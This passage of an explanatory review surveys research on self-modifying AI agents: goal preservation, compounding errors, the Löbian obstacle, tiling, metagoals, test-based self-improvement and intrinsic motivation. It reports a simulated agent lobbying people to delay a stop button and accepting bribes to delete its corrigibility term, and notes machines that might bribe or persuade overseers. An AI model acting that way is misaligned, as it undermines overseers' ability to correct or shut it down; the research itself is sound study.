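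Exploration is at risk for a different reason. Many learners occasionally take a random action in case their beliefs about the world are wrong. If a random action lowers reward by 0.2 on average and the agent takes one every ten steps, it loses 0.02 per step, or 0.2 over its whole future when γ is 0.9. An agent that expects to learn nothing useful therefore expects to gain 0.2 by deleting the habit. But it estimates the value of exploring from its current beliefs, which may contain the error that exploring would have revealed. Once it stops exploring, the error can become permanent, because later versions won't collect the evidence against it.

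An agent can also damage its ability to learn while trying to improve it. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies a learner that changes itself whenever it can prove that the change will immediately increase its utility. In one example, the learner sorts numbers into two classes with a polynomial, and can raise the polynomial's degree whenever that increases its utility. A polynomial of degree 9 can fit any labelling of ten points, even a random one, so a perfect fit to ten points is no evidence that the polynomial will classify an eleventh correctly. If nothing limits the degree, the learner can keep making apparent improvements until a good fit to the points it has seen no longer indicates how well it will classify new ones.

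Wang and colleagues proved that an agent that modifies itself keeps a guarantee of learning from any source of data if and only if there is a fixed limit on the flexibility of all the models it could reach. They proposed accepting a change only if it improves results on separate test data by a set margin and keeps flexibility under a cap that depends on the amount of data. An agent can lose the guarantee and still be able to learn. Large neural networks, for example, learn well from ordinary data even though they are flexible enough to memorise random labels. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the same concern to human oversight, arguing that an agent that can edit how it learns, or which edits it accepts, may keep its short-term performance while later corrections become less effective.

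### When the agent optimises imperfectly

Theorem 16 assumes that the agent optimises perfectly and knows exactly what each modification will do. It also assumes that the agent's beliefs and utility function depend only on its actions in the world and its observations, not on the modifications themselves. Real machines can break each of these assumptions, with different results.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the rest of the model but let the agent make small mistakes. Their agent is an ε-optimiser, which means that its choice is worth at most ε (epsilon) less than the best one available. They proved that its expected loss from step *t* onwards can be as large as

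min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

but no larger, and that some agents come within a factor of γ of this limit. The loss can therefore grow exponentially until the agent has nothing left to lose.

The growth comes from discounting, because a loss of δ at step *t* counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ at step 1. An agent that tolerates a loss of ε at step 1 will therefore tolerate a loss of up to ε/γ^(t−1) at step *t*, which is large if *t* is large and is no longer discounted when step *t* arrives.

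In this example, ε = 0.01, γ = 0.9, and a machine earns 1 at each step if it does its job and 0 if it does nothing. It installs a series of successors that work perfectly for the first 66 steps and then never work again. Measured from step 1, discounting reduces the loss from this idleness to just under 0.01 out of a possible 10, so the machine counts as an almost perfect optimiser. The table compares its loss at later steps with the worst case.

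| Step | Worst-case loss from this step on | Loss of the machine that stops after step 66 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | just under 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| 67 | 10 (the cap) | 10 |

This agent resembles the machine in Boyden's essay that gives up its work to play video games, but it stops because its first version gave slightly too little weight to the distant future, rather than out of boredom or despair.

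A machine that cannot rewrite itself avoids this decline if its decision procedure is good enough. Tětek and colleagues assume that such a machine chooses an option within 0.01 of the best one in every situation it meets. Since it always uses the same procedure, it is as reliable at step 67 as at step 1. A self-modifying machine applies that standard when it chooses its first successor, but the successor may have a lower standard, and nothing in the model restores the original.

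Errors in the goal have a different effect. Suppose the agent optimises perfectly, but its utility function differs from the correct one by up to ε = 0.01 at each step. Tětek and colleagues proved that its loss is never more than 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 when γ = 0.9, however long it runs. The factor of 2 arises because the agent can overrate a poor action and underrate the best one, each by 0.01. It may then choose an action worth 0.98 over one worth 1, and lose 0.02 at every step.

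Because each successor optimises the same slightly wrong function, the loss doesn't grow. By Theorem 16, a perfect optimiser won't install a successor that serves its function less well, so the original error stays the same size. An imperfect optimiser, however, can install a worse one, which is then less able to prevent further errors. Tětek and colleagues found that inaccurate beliefs, like a slightly wrong function, don't compound. If the agent's predictions for each step are off by up to 0.01 in probability, its loss is at most about 1.65 at every step.

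Whether the decline matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If the designers really care less about later steps, they lose at most 0.01 by their own standard. But they may care equally about every step and use discounting only because long-range planning takes too much computation, in which case an idle machine at step 67 is a disaster. A higher discount factor delays the problem. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the worst-case loss doesn't reach its cap until step 918.

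Rare events can produce a large loss much sooner, because the bound limits only the average loss over everything the agent might observe. In an example close to one by Tětek and colleagues, the agent's first observation is an alarm with a probability of one in a thousand. The agent installs a successor that works normally if the alarm doesn't sound, but never does anything useful again if it does. When γ is 0.9, the average loss is only 0.009, so the choice is within the tolerance of 0.01. If the alarm sounds, however, the agent loses everything from step 2 onwards.

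These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues did not claim that every imperfect agent would do so badly. Their model also leaves out people who could notice the decline and repair the agent. They suggest that an agent that knew it was imperfect might be more reluctant to rewrite itself, but they did not model one.

### When the agent cannot tell what a change will do

Theorem 16 gives the agent a correct prediction of how each successor will behave. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved that no automatic test can always finish and correctly decide whether a rewrite is an improvement. They described a program that runs the test on itself, then behaves badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it, so the verdict is wrong either way.

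A practical test can avoid this trap by running every candidate for a limited time, but it may then miss tasks that a candidate solves slowly. For example, a program that solves ten tasks correctly but exceeds the time limit on all of them scores 0. If an update makes it solve one task within the limit and give up on another, its score rises to 1, while the number of tasks it can solve falls to 9. After five such updates, its score is 5, and it can solve only 5 of the original 10 tasks.

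Nobody cheated in this example, and the program never changed its goal. An agent that wants to solve as many tasks as possible, and trusts the benchmark, would approve all five updates. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the test with a longer limit to reveal the lost tasks. They also stress that their impossibility proof concerns tests that must work for every possible program, so it doesn't rule out useful tests for a narrower range of changes.

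### When the world pays for a change of goal

An agent that predicts perfectly may still have good reason to change its goal. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent of the realistic type that runs a car factory and knows exactly what each action will lead to. It earns 2 points for each petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol production, and loses 2 points for each one after that. An electric car always earns 1 point. With these rewards alone, the agent lobbies people to delay pressing the button. Holtman added a correction term to the reward function that makes the agent indifferent to when they press it, and the lobbying stopped.

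The agent generally protected this reward function. In one test, it could change the value of an electric car before the button press. It was indifferent to changing the value to 0.5 or 1.5, because it would still build petrol cars. It refused to change the value to 2, because its successor might then build electric cars, which are worth less under the original function.

Holtman's Bribal Cat character then offered the agent free petrol cars to delete the correction term. The agent turned down four cars but accepted six. Its successor began lobbying at the next step, and the button press came at the end of step 9 instead of step 6. Holtman next added a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function. The agent now turned down 5,004 cars but accepted 5,006. The extra 5,000 cars are worth exactly 10,000 points, so the penalty only raised the smallest bribe the agent would accept.

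The bribe works because the Cat rewards the modification itself, whereas Theorem 16 assumes that the world responds only to the agent's other actions. The trust game described by Miller and colleagues breaks the same assumption, because Alice inspects the machine's utility function before deciding whether to help. The theorem covers a machine whose goals nobody else can see or reward, so it doesn't conflict with their argument that a machine might change its goals to win trust.

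A larger penalty would make bribery more expensive, but Holtman warned that it could distort the agent's behaviour in other ways. The agent might devote a lot of resources to protecting its reward function from remote dangers such as giant meteorites. Someone who threatened to alter the function could extort two cars from the agent, even if the threat was not very credible. And no design could survive some dangers, such as Holtman's example of an unstoppable weasel that chews through the agent's wiring and scrambles its reward function.

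### From ideal agents to trained networks

We can't reliably read a trained network's goals, so we can't tell by inspection whether it is hedonistic, ignorant or realistic. It may not fit any of the three descriptions consistently. Training usually scores a language model on separate tasks, and what happens after a task ends doesn't affect the score. If that leaves the model indifferent to its next retraining, Theorem 16 is little help in predicting whether its goals will survive.

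A network that optimises imperfectly falls outside the theorem's guarantee, but its goals won't necessarily drift. Tětek and colleagues' bound is a poor basis for a forecast, because it describes the worst successor that a slightly imperfect optimiser might choose.

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) provides some evidence about the assumption that an agent knows what its modifications will do. In the study, language models repeatedly revised themselves and decided which changes to keep. The main words describing their values survived, but a model could keep those words while adopting changes that did not detectably improve its behaviour. None of the models considered that a test result might be due to chance, and they accepted changes on the basis of a single generated conversation. Claude stopped revising itself immediately, while GPT-4o continued for 101 rounds.

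A realistic agent with judgement this poor could approve a harmful change while trying to protect its goals. The risk is greater if the change affects how the agent chooses later changes. Pu and colleagues argue that any guarantee for one version of an improvement procedure must be checked again after the procedure is revised, because the new version may accept changes that the old one would have rejected. They consider it an open question whether goals would persist through many such revisions in systems built on language models.

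## Proofs about trusting a more capable successor

In Everitt and colleagues' theorem, the realistic agent knows exactly how each successor will behave. A machine that builds a more capable successor can't know this, because if it could work out everything the successor would do, it would already be as capable. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. In a paper summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares concluded that a machine therefore has to judge a smarter successor in abstract terms. They called this *Vingean reflection*.

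People similarly trust their future selves. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of someone visiting a new city who plans the drive but not every step on foot, and trusts their later self to work out the rest. Standard decision theory can't represent this kind of trust because it assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. An agent that knew its successor would choose the best action would therefore also know which action that was.

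Fallenstein and Soares therefore used formal proof as their model of abstract reasoning. A short proof can establish, for instance, that a program never divides by zero, without anyone checking every possible input. They thought it unlikely that real machines would base all their behaviour on proofs, but they knew of no better formal model.

### The Gödel machine

The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the early 2000s. It contains a program that searches for proofs about the machine itself. The machine can rewrite any part of its own code, including the proof searcher, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Usefulness is measured by a formal utility function that accounts for expected future rewards and the computing time needed to get them.

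Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied a simpler machine with a similar structure. It has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component may suggest a different action, with a proof that it has at least as much expected utility as the default. A simple checker examines the proof, and if the proof fails, the machine takes the default action. The machine's safety depends on the checker and the axioms, so its builders don't need to limit how inventive the untrusted component is.

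A Gödel machine compares each rewrite with continuing to run its current code, which might find other rewrites later. Fallenstein and Soares expected this to make the required proofs very hard to find. Their own machine makes an easier comparison but still has difficulty approving a successor of the same design.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose the parent wants to install a faster successor, and both reason in the same formal system, T. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules in which a computer can check every proof. The parent has to prove that the successor will do at least as well as the default, and it gets stuck as follows:

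1. The successor departs from the default only when it has a proof in T that another action is at least as good.
2. The parent doesn't know which actions the successor will find proofs for.
3. To approve the successor, the parent therefore needs a general principle: if T proves that an action is at least as good as the default, then it really is.
4. The parent also reasons in T, so T would have to prove that its own proofs are trustworthy.

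Logicians call a system *sound* if everything it proves is true. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Martin Löb proved a stronger result in 1955, that if such a system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. A system that proved this conditional for every statement would prove every statement, including false ones.

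The proof uses a sentence about itself. Let P be any claim, such as "it is safe to switch off the reactor's cooling", and let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then P". Gödel's methods make it possible to write such a sentence in the language of arithmetic. Now suppose that T proves "if P is provable, then P is true". The following argument works inside T:

1. Assume that T proves L. A computer can check that proof, so T also proves the statement "T proves L".
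2. Together, L and "T proves L" give P, so T proves P.
3. If P is provable, it is true. So P is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if T proves L, then P. But that is exactly what L states, so T has now proved L.
5. A computer can check this proof too, so T proves "T proves L", and P follows.

The argument holds whether or not the cooling is safe to switch off. In Fallenstein and Soares's machine, a parent that fully trusted its own system could prove that every action is at least as good as the default, and the checker would then approve any action. Without that trust, the parent stays consistent but can't approve even an obviously safe upgrade. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle. A better theorem prover would not remove it, because no consistent system of this kind contains the proof the parent needs.

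Despite this obstacle, a machine can use another machine's proofs if it checks them. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. The machine can't act on the assistant's report of a proof alone, even if it knows that the assistant reasons correctly in the same system, but it can fetch the proof and check it line by line. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the assistant still saves work, though some proofs are too long to check at all. A successor raises a harder problem because the parent must approve it before the successor has produced any proofs.

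One objection is that programmers routinely prove useful facts about software, and Gödel's and Löb's theorems rarely prevent this. Those proofs usually concern fixed properties of the code. For example, a parent could prove, without assuming anything about its successor's reasoning, that the successor has no instruction for opening a certain valve. The obstacle appears only when safety depends on whether the successor's future conclusions are true. A highly capable successor would often have to rely on its own conclusions, but it is unclear how many of them would need the certainty of a proof.

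### Trust that runs out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a simple way round the obstacle that works for a limited time. It uses a series of systems that starts with T0, the standard axioms of mathematics. T1 is T0 plus axioms stating that whatever T0 proves is true, T2 extends T1 in the same way, and so on. Löb's theorem allows this because no system in the series contains axioms stating its own soundness, only that of the system below it. Each parent can therefore approve a successor that reasons in the system below its own.

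| Rewrites so far | System the machine reasons in | System it can approve in a successor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | T5 | T4 |
| 1 | T4 | T3 |
| 2 | T3 | T2 |
| 3 | T2 | T1 |
| 4 | T1 | T0 |
| 5 | T0 | None |

The successor may be faster and better at finding proofs, but it has fewer axioms to reason from. After five rewrites, the machine can't justify a sixth by this method. Starting at a higher level only delays this limit. A machine that started at level one million and rewrote itself once a second would run out of levels in less than 12 days.

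### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares showed what can go wrong when a machine trusts its successors with no limit on the number of rewrites. Suppose a machine's only goal is to press a button at some point, no matter when. At each step, it can press the button, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step.

The machine reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that a still later self will do so. It trusts that proof, so it concludes that a later self will press the button and that waiting is fine. Every later self reasons the same way, so none ever presses the button. Boyden's fear of machines that stop doing anything can therefore come true even if every version of the machine keeps the original goal and none gets bored or distracted.

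The Löbian obstacle prevents a machine that reasons from the standard axioms of mathematics from proving that waiting is acceptable, so the machine presses the button and avoids the paradox. Demski and Garrabrant say a good theory must fit in the narrow range between agents that can't trust their future selves and agents that trust them without reason.

Using a different system for each successor does not help by itself. Yudkowsky (2013) reported a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if each system in an infinite series proves the next one sound, then every system in the series has only *nonstandard models*. These are interpretations with extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number (0, 1, 2 and so on). In such an interpretation, "the machine presses the button after some number of steps" can be true even if the machine does not press it after any ordinary number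 of steps.

A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* traced the error to a missing base case. Each machine relies on a later one to press the button, and none has to press it itself. If the chain must end, for instance because the machine can wait for at most 100 steps, the last version has to press the button. The commenter therefore doubted that the paradox was a problem. A countdown does solve it, but as a general rule for rewrites it allows only a finite number of approved successors, as the series from T5 to T0 does.

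Fallenstein and Soares found a more promising solution by limiting what a machine trusts its successors about. There is an infinite series of sound formal systems in which each can trust the next one's proofs of any claim that a finite check would expose if it were false. "The machine never destroys the world" is such a claim, at least if a computer could simulate that world, because the simulation would show the destruction after a finite number of steps. "The machine will eventually press the button" is not, because no finite wait can refute it. A machine that limits its trust in this way can approve rewrites indefinitely.

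The same method works for comparing plans if the machine discounts future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a maximum reward of 1 per step, all rewards after the first 50 steps are worth at most about 0.05 in total, and those after the first 100 at most about 0.0003. If one plan is worse than another, the machine can find this out by calculating over enough steps. A machine that discounts would also press the button at once, because a press worth 1 now is worth only 0.9 at the next step. But discounting also makes the machine give less and less weight to the distant future, which its designers may not want.

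### Weaker notions of truth and knowledge

Weaver kept the machine's trust general but replaced truth with a weaker property, *assertibility*, which means having a perfect rational justification. His system includes the rule that if A holds, then A is assertible, but it omits the reverse rule. Löb's argument needs a rule like the omitted one at step 3, where it moves from a provable claim to a true one. Weaver proved that his system can then affirm that everything it proves is assertible, including what it proves using that affirmation.

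Suppose a machine is allowed to act once it has established A, and it proves that A is either true or provable. Intuitively, it should be able to act, but in an ordinary system it may be unable to derive A. In Weaver's system, either possibility implies that A is assertible, so a machine that is allowed to act on assertible claims can act.

Designers who use this system must accept assertibility as good enough for action, because the machine can't generally infer that a statement is true from the fact that it is assertible. If a successor proves that A is assertible, its parent can conclude only that it is assertible that A is assertible, and more layers can accumulate in the same way. Weaver showed that, if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system will never endorse a false statement of arithmetic, however many layers there are. He also had to give up the general rule "A or not A"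 for claims about assertibility.

Standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists and computer scientists use to model rational agents, have the same problem as ordinary proof systems. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, showed that several of them fail when agents can consider sentences about their own beliefs. Löb's argument also requires that an agent draw consequences from its beliefs, believe everything its logic proves, and have introspection, meaning that whenever it believes something, it believes that it believes it. Ahrenbach took all of these conditions except introspection as given for a human-like reasoner, and proposed two weaker logics to which the theorem does not apply. Introspection is harder to give up for a machine whose beliefs are the theorems of a formal system, because such a system can verify its own proofs.

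### Tiling with probabilities

A property of an agent *tiles* if agents that have it have no motive to change it, so that it repeats from one version to the next like tiles on a floor. Most early work on tiling concerned agents that act only on proofs. Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents that reason with probabilities, which suggested that tiling might be easier to achieve with them. But Fallenstein and Soares pointed out that one early probabilistic system has almost the same problem with the procrastination paradox.

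*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. These agents use updateless decision theory, under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. An agent that already acts this way should have little reason to rewrite itself to restrict its future choices.

Demski and colleagues prove in a few lines that an agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself if it chooses its entire policy in one calculation and the world is "fair", meaning that the agent's results depend only on its outward behaviour. For every policy that involves a rewrite, another policy behaves identically without one and scores just as well. The fairness assumption rules out Holtman's Bribal Cat, which rewards an agent for editing its own reward function. The Vingean problem doesn't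 arise either, because the agent has worked out all its future choices in advance and doesn't need to trust a successor.

Demski and colleagues' main theorem concerns an agent that makes one choice at a time and knows only the procedure by which it will make the others. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It wins $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds, and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other choice is red, pressing red has the higher expected payoff, even though two greens would pay more than two reds. The agent would then have a reason to rewrite itself, so the theorem has to assume that such failures don't occur. It also assumes that each rewrite changes the agent's response to only one observation.

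The most important assumption is that the agent trusts its future choices, valuing "whatever I will choose" at least as highly as the best specific action it could name now. Demski and colleagues compared this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and they admitted that the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle.

A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes this assumption and finds that the error carries over without growing. If the agent undervalues its future choice by 0.05, the advantage it sees in a rewrite that fixes the choice in advance is at most 0.05. For tiling, the error must also shrink towards zero as the agent learns, uniformly across all the choices a rewrite might affect. Some rewrites may be impossible to learn about at all because, as Demski and colleagues noted, an agent can't observe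 the full consequences of a permanent change to itself in any finite time.

A realistic theory would also need to describe an agent that hasn't finished thinking. Demski and colleagues start from *logical induction*, a way to assign probabilities to claims an agent hasn't yet had time to prove or refute. Roughly, it requires that no simple, quickly computable betting strategy can reliably take money from the agent. Logical inductors have useful properties for reasoning about themselves, but their early beliefs can be almost anything. This is a problem for updateless decision theory, which relies on what the agent would have chosen at the start. Demski and colleagues suggest extra conditions that might solve the problem, but only conjecture that these would lead to a tiling theorem.

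### Goals that settle down

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2024) proposed a looser kind of guarantee. He suggested giving the machine a *metagoal*, a goal about how its goals should change. One kind of metagoal aims for the machine's goals to become stable, while another lets them keep changing, but only at a moderate pace. Goertzel doubted that designers could protect a machine's goals by making part of its code unchangeable, because the machine might adapt the rest of its code to get around the fixed part, or persuade or bribe someone to alter it.

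The metagoal for settling down requires each change to be smaller than the one before. If G(t) is the machine's set of goals at time *t*, and d measures the distance between two sets of goals, the rule is

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t−N))

where N is the time between comparisons and c is a fixed number below 1. If the initial change has size 1 and c is 0.5, all the changes together add up to less than 2. If c is 0.9, they can add up to almost 10.

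Goertzel used the contraction mapping theorem to predict where the process ends. If each step of a process shrinks the distance between any two points by at least a fixed proportion, the process has exactly one fixed point and approaches it from every starting point. Because chance events keep disturbing a real machine, Goertzel applied the theorem to the probabilities of its possible states. At the fixed point, the machine's goals still fluctuate slightly, but the overall pattern stays the same.

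However, a machine's stable goals may differ from its original ones. For example, suppose each redesign halves the weight a machine puts on paperclips and then adds 30 percentage points. One machine starts out caring only about paperclips, and another starts out not caring about them at all.

| Redesigns | Weight on paperclips, starting at 100% | Weight on paperclips, starting at 0% |
|---|---|---|
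| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 80% | 30% |
| 2 | 70% | 45% |
| 3 | 65% | 52.5% |
| Limit | 60% | 60% |

Each change is half the size of the last, so both machines satisfy the metagoal for any c above 0.5. But they end up with the same goals, and neither keeps the goals it started with. Where the contraction theorem applies, it rules out path-dependence because a machine reaches the same final goals from any starting point, even a carefully chosen one. The metagoal alone doesn't rule out path-dependence, because a machine can make ever smaller changes and still settle on different goals depending on the direction of the early changes.

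The result also depends on how the designers measure distance. Deleting "never" from "never erase customer data" barely changes the wording but greatly changes the behaviour. Goertzel's more flexible versions let the metagoal and the measure of distance evolve gradually, so either might drift as well. For goals that keep changing at a moderate pace, he used Schauder's theorem, which doesn't require changes to shrink. It guarantees that a continuous process on a suitable set of states has at least one fixed point, but there may be many, and repeating the process may not lead to any of them. The machine would have to search for one, which could take a great deal of computation. Goertzel described his proofs as sketches and hoped that developers would try metagoals on existing systems before the theory was complete.

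### Testing in place of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites its own code, but replaced the proof with tests on coding benchmarks, which made the idea practical. Nobody knows how to prove that a new prompt or tool will help a language model repair software, but running the modified agent on a set of repairs shows within hours whether it does. Testing also avoids the Löbian obstacle, because the system never has to establish that its successor's reasoning is sound. The number of rewrites therefore has no fixed limit.

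Testing gives much weaker assurance than proof, because a proof covers every case its axioms describe, whereas a test covers only the cases in the sample. If an agent passes 300 randomly chosen tests without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence, and even that estimate holds only if later tasks resemble the tests. The risks also compound, as they did for the paperclip machine: if each accepted change has a 1% chance of adding a serious fault that the tests miss, the chance of getting through 100 changes without one is only 37%. Such a fault may then affect how the agent builds the next version.

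Benchmarks also measure how well an agent works now, while a Gödel machine would have to prove that a rewrite benefits it over its whole future. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's coding score doesn't reliably indicate its potential for further self-improvement. For example, an agent that scores 40% might lead only to descendants that score 42%, while one that scores 35% leads to descendants that score 50%. A search that favours the agent with the highest current score would tend to neglect the one with better descendants. Wang and colleagues proposed a measure inspired by the biological clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants.

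A proof is only as good as its axioms and utility function. A Gödel machine whose utility function counted benchmark points could prove that a rewrite would earn more of them, even if the rewrite made the agent worse at real repairs. Fallenstein and Soares expected advanced machines to use formal logic only for properties of a successor's code that they needed to be very sure of. A developer could do the same today by proving that no rewrite can change the program that runs the tests, and using the tests to check the language model's behaviour.

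## Theories of motivation that needs no external reward

A machine whose utility function counts paperclips needs no external reward. It works out which actions lead to more paperclips and takes them. A reinforcement learner, by contrast, tries actions, receives a reward for each, and adjusts its policy so that well-rewarded actions become more frequent. If the rewards stop, it stops learning, but it can still follow the policy it already has.

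The question of lasting motivation therefore has two versions. For a machine with a utility function, it is whether the function always leaves something worth doing. For a learner, it is where the next reward will come from when people no longer supply one. Researchers usually answer the second with an intrinsic reward, which they add to the external one:

total reward = external reward + β × intrinsic reward

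The number β sets the weight of the intrinsic reward. If the external reward is always zero, the learner depends entirely on a score it computes itself, using a formula that a person chose.

### Surprise

The simplest intrinsic reward is prediction error. The agent's *world model* predicts the next observation from the current state and action, and the agent's reward is the distance between that prediction and the actual observation. If a robot predicts that a ball will land 3 metres away and it lands 5 metres away, the reward is 2. When the model predicts probabilities, the reward can be *surprisal*, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the observation. An event with a probability of 1 in 2 gives a reward of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 gives 10 bits.

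In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They withheld both the game score and the signal that a game had ended. With the better of two ways of encoding the screen, the curious agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels and defeated bosses. Two curious agents playing Pong against each other learned to keep the ball in play so long that the game software malfunctioned.

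The curious agents also learned to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict. Burda and colleagues suggested that curiosity worked well because game designers lead players from one new thing to the next. However, random play is a weak baseline, and in a few games the curious agents did worse than random play.

### The noisy TV and learning progress

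Rewarding surprise works poorly when part of the world is random. Burda and colleagues built a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the far end. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, while agents with an added curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. When the team added a television to the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random, learning slowed drastically, although some runs eventually succeeded. In this *noisy TV problem*, the television keeps surprising the agents because they cannot learn to predict a random channel.

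Rewarding novelty helps only in some cases. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that a novelty-seeking agent would tire of a television that shuffles a few preset images, but one that keeps showing new images could hold its attention forever.

A better solution is to reward *learning progress*, the fall in prediction error when the agent updates its model:

reward = error before the update − error after the update

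If the robot would now predict that the ball lands at 4.5 metres, its error has fallen from 2 to 0.5, and the reward is 1.5. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) gives a more general version, in which an agent stores everything it has observed, looks for ways to compress the record, and earns a reward for each bit it saves. A law of gravity, for instance, is a short piece of code that compresses a long record of falling objects. The agent soon has nothing left to compress in a dark room and can never compress a screen of white noise, so both are boring to it.

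Suppose an agent can either study a device or watch a noisy television. Its error about the device starts at 100 and falls by 20% with each step of study, while its error about the television is always 50.

| Steps of study so far | Surprise from the device | Learning progress from the device | Surprise from the TV | Learning progress from the TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| 3 | 51.2 | 10.2 | 50 | 0 |
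| 4 | 41.0 | 8.2 | 50 | 0 |
| 10 | 10.7 | 2.1 | 50 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 50 | 0 |

An agent that chooses the larger immediate surprise leaves the device after four steps and watches television from then on. An agent that seeks learning progress never switches, but its reward shrinks towards zero, and its total reward from the device cannot exceed 100. If each step of study also subtracts 1 from its reward for energy use, it stops after 14 steps with an error of 4.4 remaining. Without the television, surprise would also shrink towards zero, since in this series it is always five times the learning progress.

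Experiments show the same decline. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, tested a learning-progress reward on sequences of handwritten digits, some predictable and some random. The reward fell to zero for both after about 150 steps. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the reward shrank as the agent exhausted the areas it knew, then jumped when the agent entered a new region after about 20 million steps. Learning progress can therefore motivate an agent for as long as it keeps finding something new to learn.

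Measuring progress is also difficult. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, built a grid in which half the cells always show the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels and the other half show random pixels on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured each agent's average error on the predictable half:

| What guided the agent | Final error |
|---|---|
| Surprise | 7.11 |
| Learning progress over one update | 2.94 |
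| Random movement | 2.35 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |

Guessing mid-grey for every pixel would give an error of about 7.07, so the surprise-seeking agent had learned essentially nothing about the predictable half. The agent rewarded for learning progress did worse than random movement because a single update gives a very noisy estimate of progress. Random movement is also unusually effective in this grid, which has no interior walls. Bhaskara and Wang's own method trains a second network to estimate how much error will remain in each cell after learning, and rewards only the error above that level.

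### Information gain

Another way to ignore noise is to reward changes in the agent's beliefs. *Information gain* is the agent's uncertainty before an observation minus its uncertainty afterwards, both measured in bits. Suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Tails would prove that the coin is fair, and heads would raise the probability that it has two heads to two-thirds. On average, the first toss yields 0.31 bits of information about the coin. Once the agent knows that the coin is fair, each further toss still carries 1 bit of surprisal but no information about the coin.

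The computer scientist Laurent Orseau developed two kinds of knowledge-seeking agent. His *entropy-seeking* agent looks for observations it can't predict, while a later *information-seeking* agent, designed with colleagues, maximises expected information gain. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), both learn well in worlds without randomness, but noise distracts the entropy-seeker. A software demonstration in *AIXIjs* (2017) placed a source of random signals next to the agents' starting point. The entropy-seekers stayed to watch it, while the information-seeker explored normally.

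Information gain can run out as well. An agent cannot expect to remove more uncertainty than it has, so one that starts with a thousand equally likely theories can expect to gain at most about 10 bits, however long it runs. The motive lasts indefinitely only if the agent has unlimited possibilities to consider and its world keeps providing evidence to distinguish between them.

### Empowerment

*Empowerment* rewards an agent for the influence it could have over its own future inputs. For an agent in state *s*, it is

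max over *p*(A) of I(A; S′ | *s*)

where A is the agent's action, S′ is its next sensor reading, and I measures in bits how much the action reveals about the reading. The maximum is over every way the agent could mix its actions. If each action has a certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. A robot whose four moves lead to four different squares has 2 bits. In a corner, where two of the moves leave it in place, it has three possible results and 1.58 bits. In a locked box it has none.

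In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) motivate the concept of empowerment by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, because the corkscrew adds an option. Salge et al. treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, so an agent that seeks empowerment has a reason to stay alive. It also has no interest in a television whose picture it can't affect.

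Empowerment measures what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. Salge and colleagues note that an agent with high empowerment is satisfied even if it knows little about its surroundings. A robot that has reached the most open part of a room has no reason to move, so an agent with this motive can stay at a fixed point without losing any reward.

### The delusion box

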